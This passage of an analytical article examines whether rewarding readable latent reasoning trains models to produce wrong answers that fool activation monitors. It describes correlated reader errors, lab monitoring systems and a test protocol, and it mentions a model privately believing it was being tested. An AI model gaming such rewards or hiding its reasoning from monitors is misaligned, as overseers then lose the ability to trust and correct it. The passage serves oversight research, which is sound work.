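Some researchers would allow training on any measure of good behaviour, internal or not, as long as the developer keeps other measures that fail in different ways out of training. The Google DeepMind researcher similarly argues, in replies to critics, that if training breaks linear probes, more flexible probes may still work, as may models trained to answer questions about activations.

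Whether this works depends on how strongly the readers' errors are correlated. Take the earlier example of a model that answers 33% of problems correctly, with readable traces for 84% of its right answers and 25% of its wrong ones. Suppose a held-out reader has the same rates. Training then makes every answer readable to the first reader without making any more of them right. It does this by making the model produce more of the kinds of wrong answer that already fooled the first reader. Let $q$ be the share of those answers that also fool the held-out reader. Assuming that right answers still look readable to it 84% of the time, the share of all answers it finds readable is

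$$0.33 \times 0.84 + 0.67 \times q$$

| Overlap between the readers' errors ($q$) | All answers readable to the held-out reader | Right, if readable to it |
|---|---|---|
| 25% (unrelated errors) | 44% | 62% |
| 50% | 61% | 45% |
| 80% | 81% | 34% |

If the errors are unrelated, the first reader's figure rises from 44% to 100% while the held-out reader's stays at 44%, and the developer can see that something is wrong. If the errors overlap by 80%, both figures rise sharply even though the model has not improved. Agreement between two readers is therefore reassuring only if there is good reason to think they make different mistakes.

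A developer can estimate $q$ before training by applying both readers to the same wrong answers. The estimate may be too low, because training can lead the model to kinds of answers that were rare at the start and that fool both readers. Wong and colleagues' held-out judges got worse along with the one used in training, which is a reason to take this risk seriously. A short trial run that tracks both readers would give a better estimate.

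Two tools that read a model's activations can make the same errors. Probes trained on the same labels inherit the same labelling mistakes, even if they read different layers. A probe and a verbalizer that both read the last latent token would both miss a calculation that the model had moved to an earlier token. An answer key avoids these shared errors because it doesn't depend on the activations, but it covers only questions with known answers.

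### What laboratories do now

Tools that read a model's internals are now part of routine monitoring. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system for monitoring the company's own AI agents. Activation probes are the first layer, followed by a model that reviews activity, an agent that investigates, an automated investigation and a human response. The system also covers every reinforcement learning run of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI treats the question of how to monitor agents without giving them a reason to evade monitoring as a separate problem. To measure alignment more broadly, OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) combines fixed tests with monitoring and adversarial audits.

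Anthropic now runs monitors in production that are built on tools for translating activations into text, though Lindsey says these tools are not reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. He adds that the need for them is becoming more urgent as written reasoning gets harder to rely on. OpenAI, for example, has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol's. *Technical primer* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, warns that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could degrade as AI develops.

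These developments weaken one argument in the Google DeepMind researcher's post, that interpretability had yet to prove useful as a test. Laboratories now look for misbehaviour with detectors that read a model's internals, and if written reasoning becomes less informative, they will have fewer ways to notice that a detector has stopped working. Monitoring a model doesn't put a detector's score into the reward, but a developer who wants to do that now has more to lose.

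### A test protocol for a legibility reward

A developer who still wants to reward readable steps could find out what that reward does with a fairly small experiment. They would train two models from the same starting point, on the same problems and for the same number of training steps, rewarding one only for correct answers and the other for both correct answers and legibility. Without the first model, the developer couldn't separate the effect of the legibility reward from the changes that ordinary training causes. The developer should decide beforehand which results would count as failure, then run five tests on the starting model and both trained models.

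| Test | What it would catch | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Outside labels of correctness | Readability that rises while accuracy doesn't | Mistakes in the labels, and right answers reached by luck |
| Share of wrong answers that look readable | Mistakes that have come to look sound | Whether the readable steps produced the answer |
| Retrained reader | Steps that have changed form, so that the old reader can't follow them | Steps that this type of reader can't detect at all |
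| Reader of another kind | Adaptation to one type of reader | Blind spots that both readers share |
| Causal test | Readable steps that the answer doesn't depend on | A wrong method that the model really uses |

The labels should come from a source that was not used in the reward, ideally an answer key or a checking program. They also make the second test possible. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 25% to 35% in the share of wrong answers that are readable, the developer needs about 330 wrong answers from each model, or roughly 490 graded problems at 33% accuracy. It also helps to compare only the problems that both models get wrong. If training fixes the easier problems, the remaining errors are on harder ones, where steps were less readable to begin with, and this could hide a real increase.

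In the third test, the developer trains a new reader on the finished model's activations. If the old reader fails and the new one works, the information is still there in a different form, and the developer can keep monitoring the model, though some of the training reward was probably based on bad readings. If both fail, the steps may be gone, or they may be in a form that this type of reader can't find. The developer should keep the new reader out of any further training, because adding it to the reward would begin the repeated retraining that worried the Google DeepMind researcher.

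A second tool for reading a model's internals should differ from the first in as many ways as possible. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took a similar approach when they audited Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. Their verbalizer's descriptions suggested that the model sometimes believed it was being tested without saying so. They checked this kind of finding with other interpretability techniques and by varying the prompt. The prompt changes are especially valuable because they test behaviour and so don't share the weaknesses of tools that read activations.

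The causal test could use twin problems like Ouali and colleagues'. In a twin of the problem about Carmen's puzzles, she solves 5 crosswords instead of 3, so the steps are 50, 40 and 90. The developer inserts the twin's latent tokens while the model answers the original problem. If the decoded steps show 50 and 90 but the answer is still 70, the readable steps aren't producing the answer. The developer should compare the result with the starting model's, because dependence on latent tokens can fall while accuracy rises, as it did in FLaRe's second stage of training.

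A model that consistently adds instead of subtracting in Bailey's problem could pass the last three tests, because the old and new readers could both read its steps and its answer would depend on them. Only the labels and the count of readable wrong answers would reveal the mistake, so no combination of internal readers can replace graded answers.

The tests also become less reliable with repeated use, because adjusting the reward until a model passes is a slow way of training on them. The developer could use the retrained reader and one set of graded problems to guide these adjustments, and save the causal test and a fresh set of problems for the final version. If the final version fails, the developer needs new problems, and preferably another causal test, before judging the next attempt.
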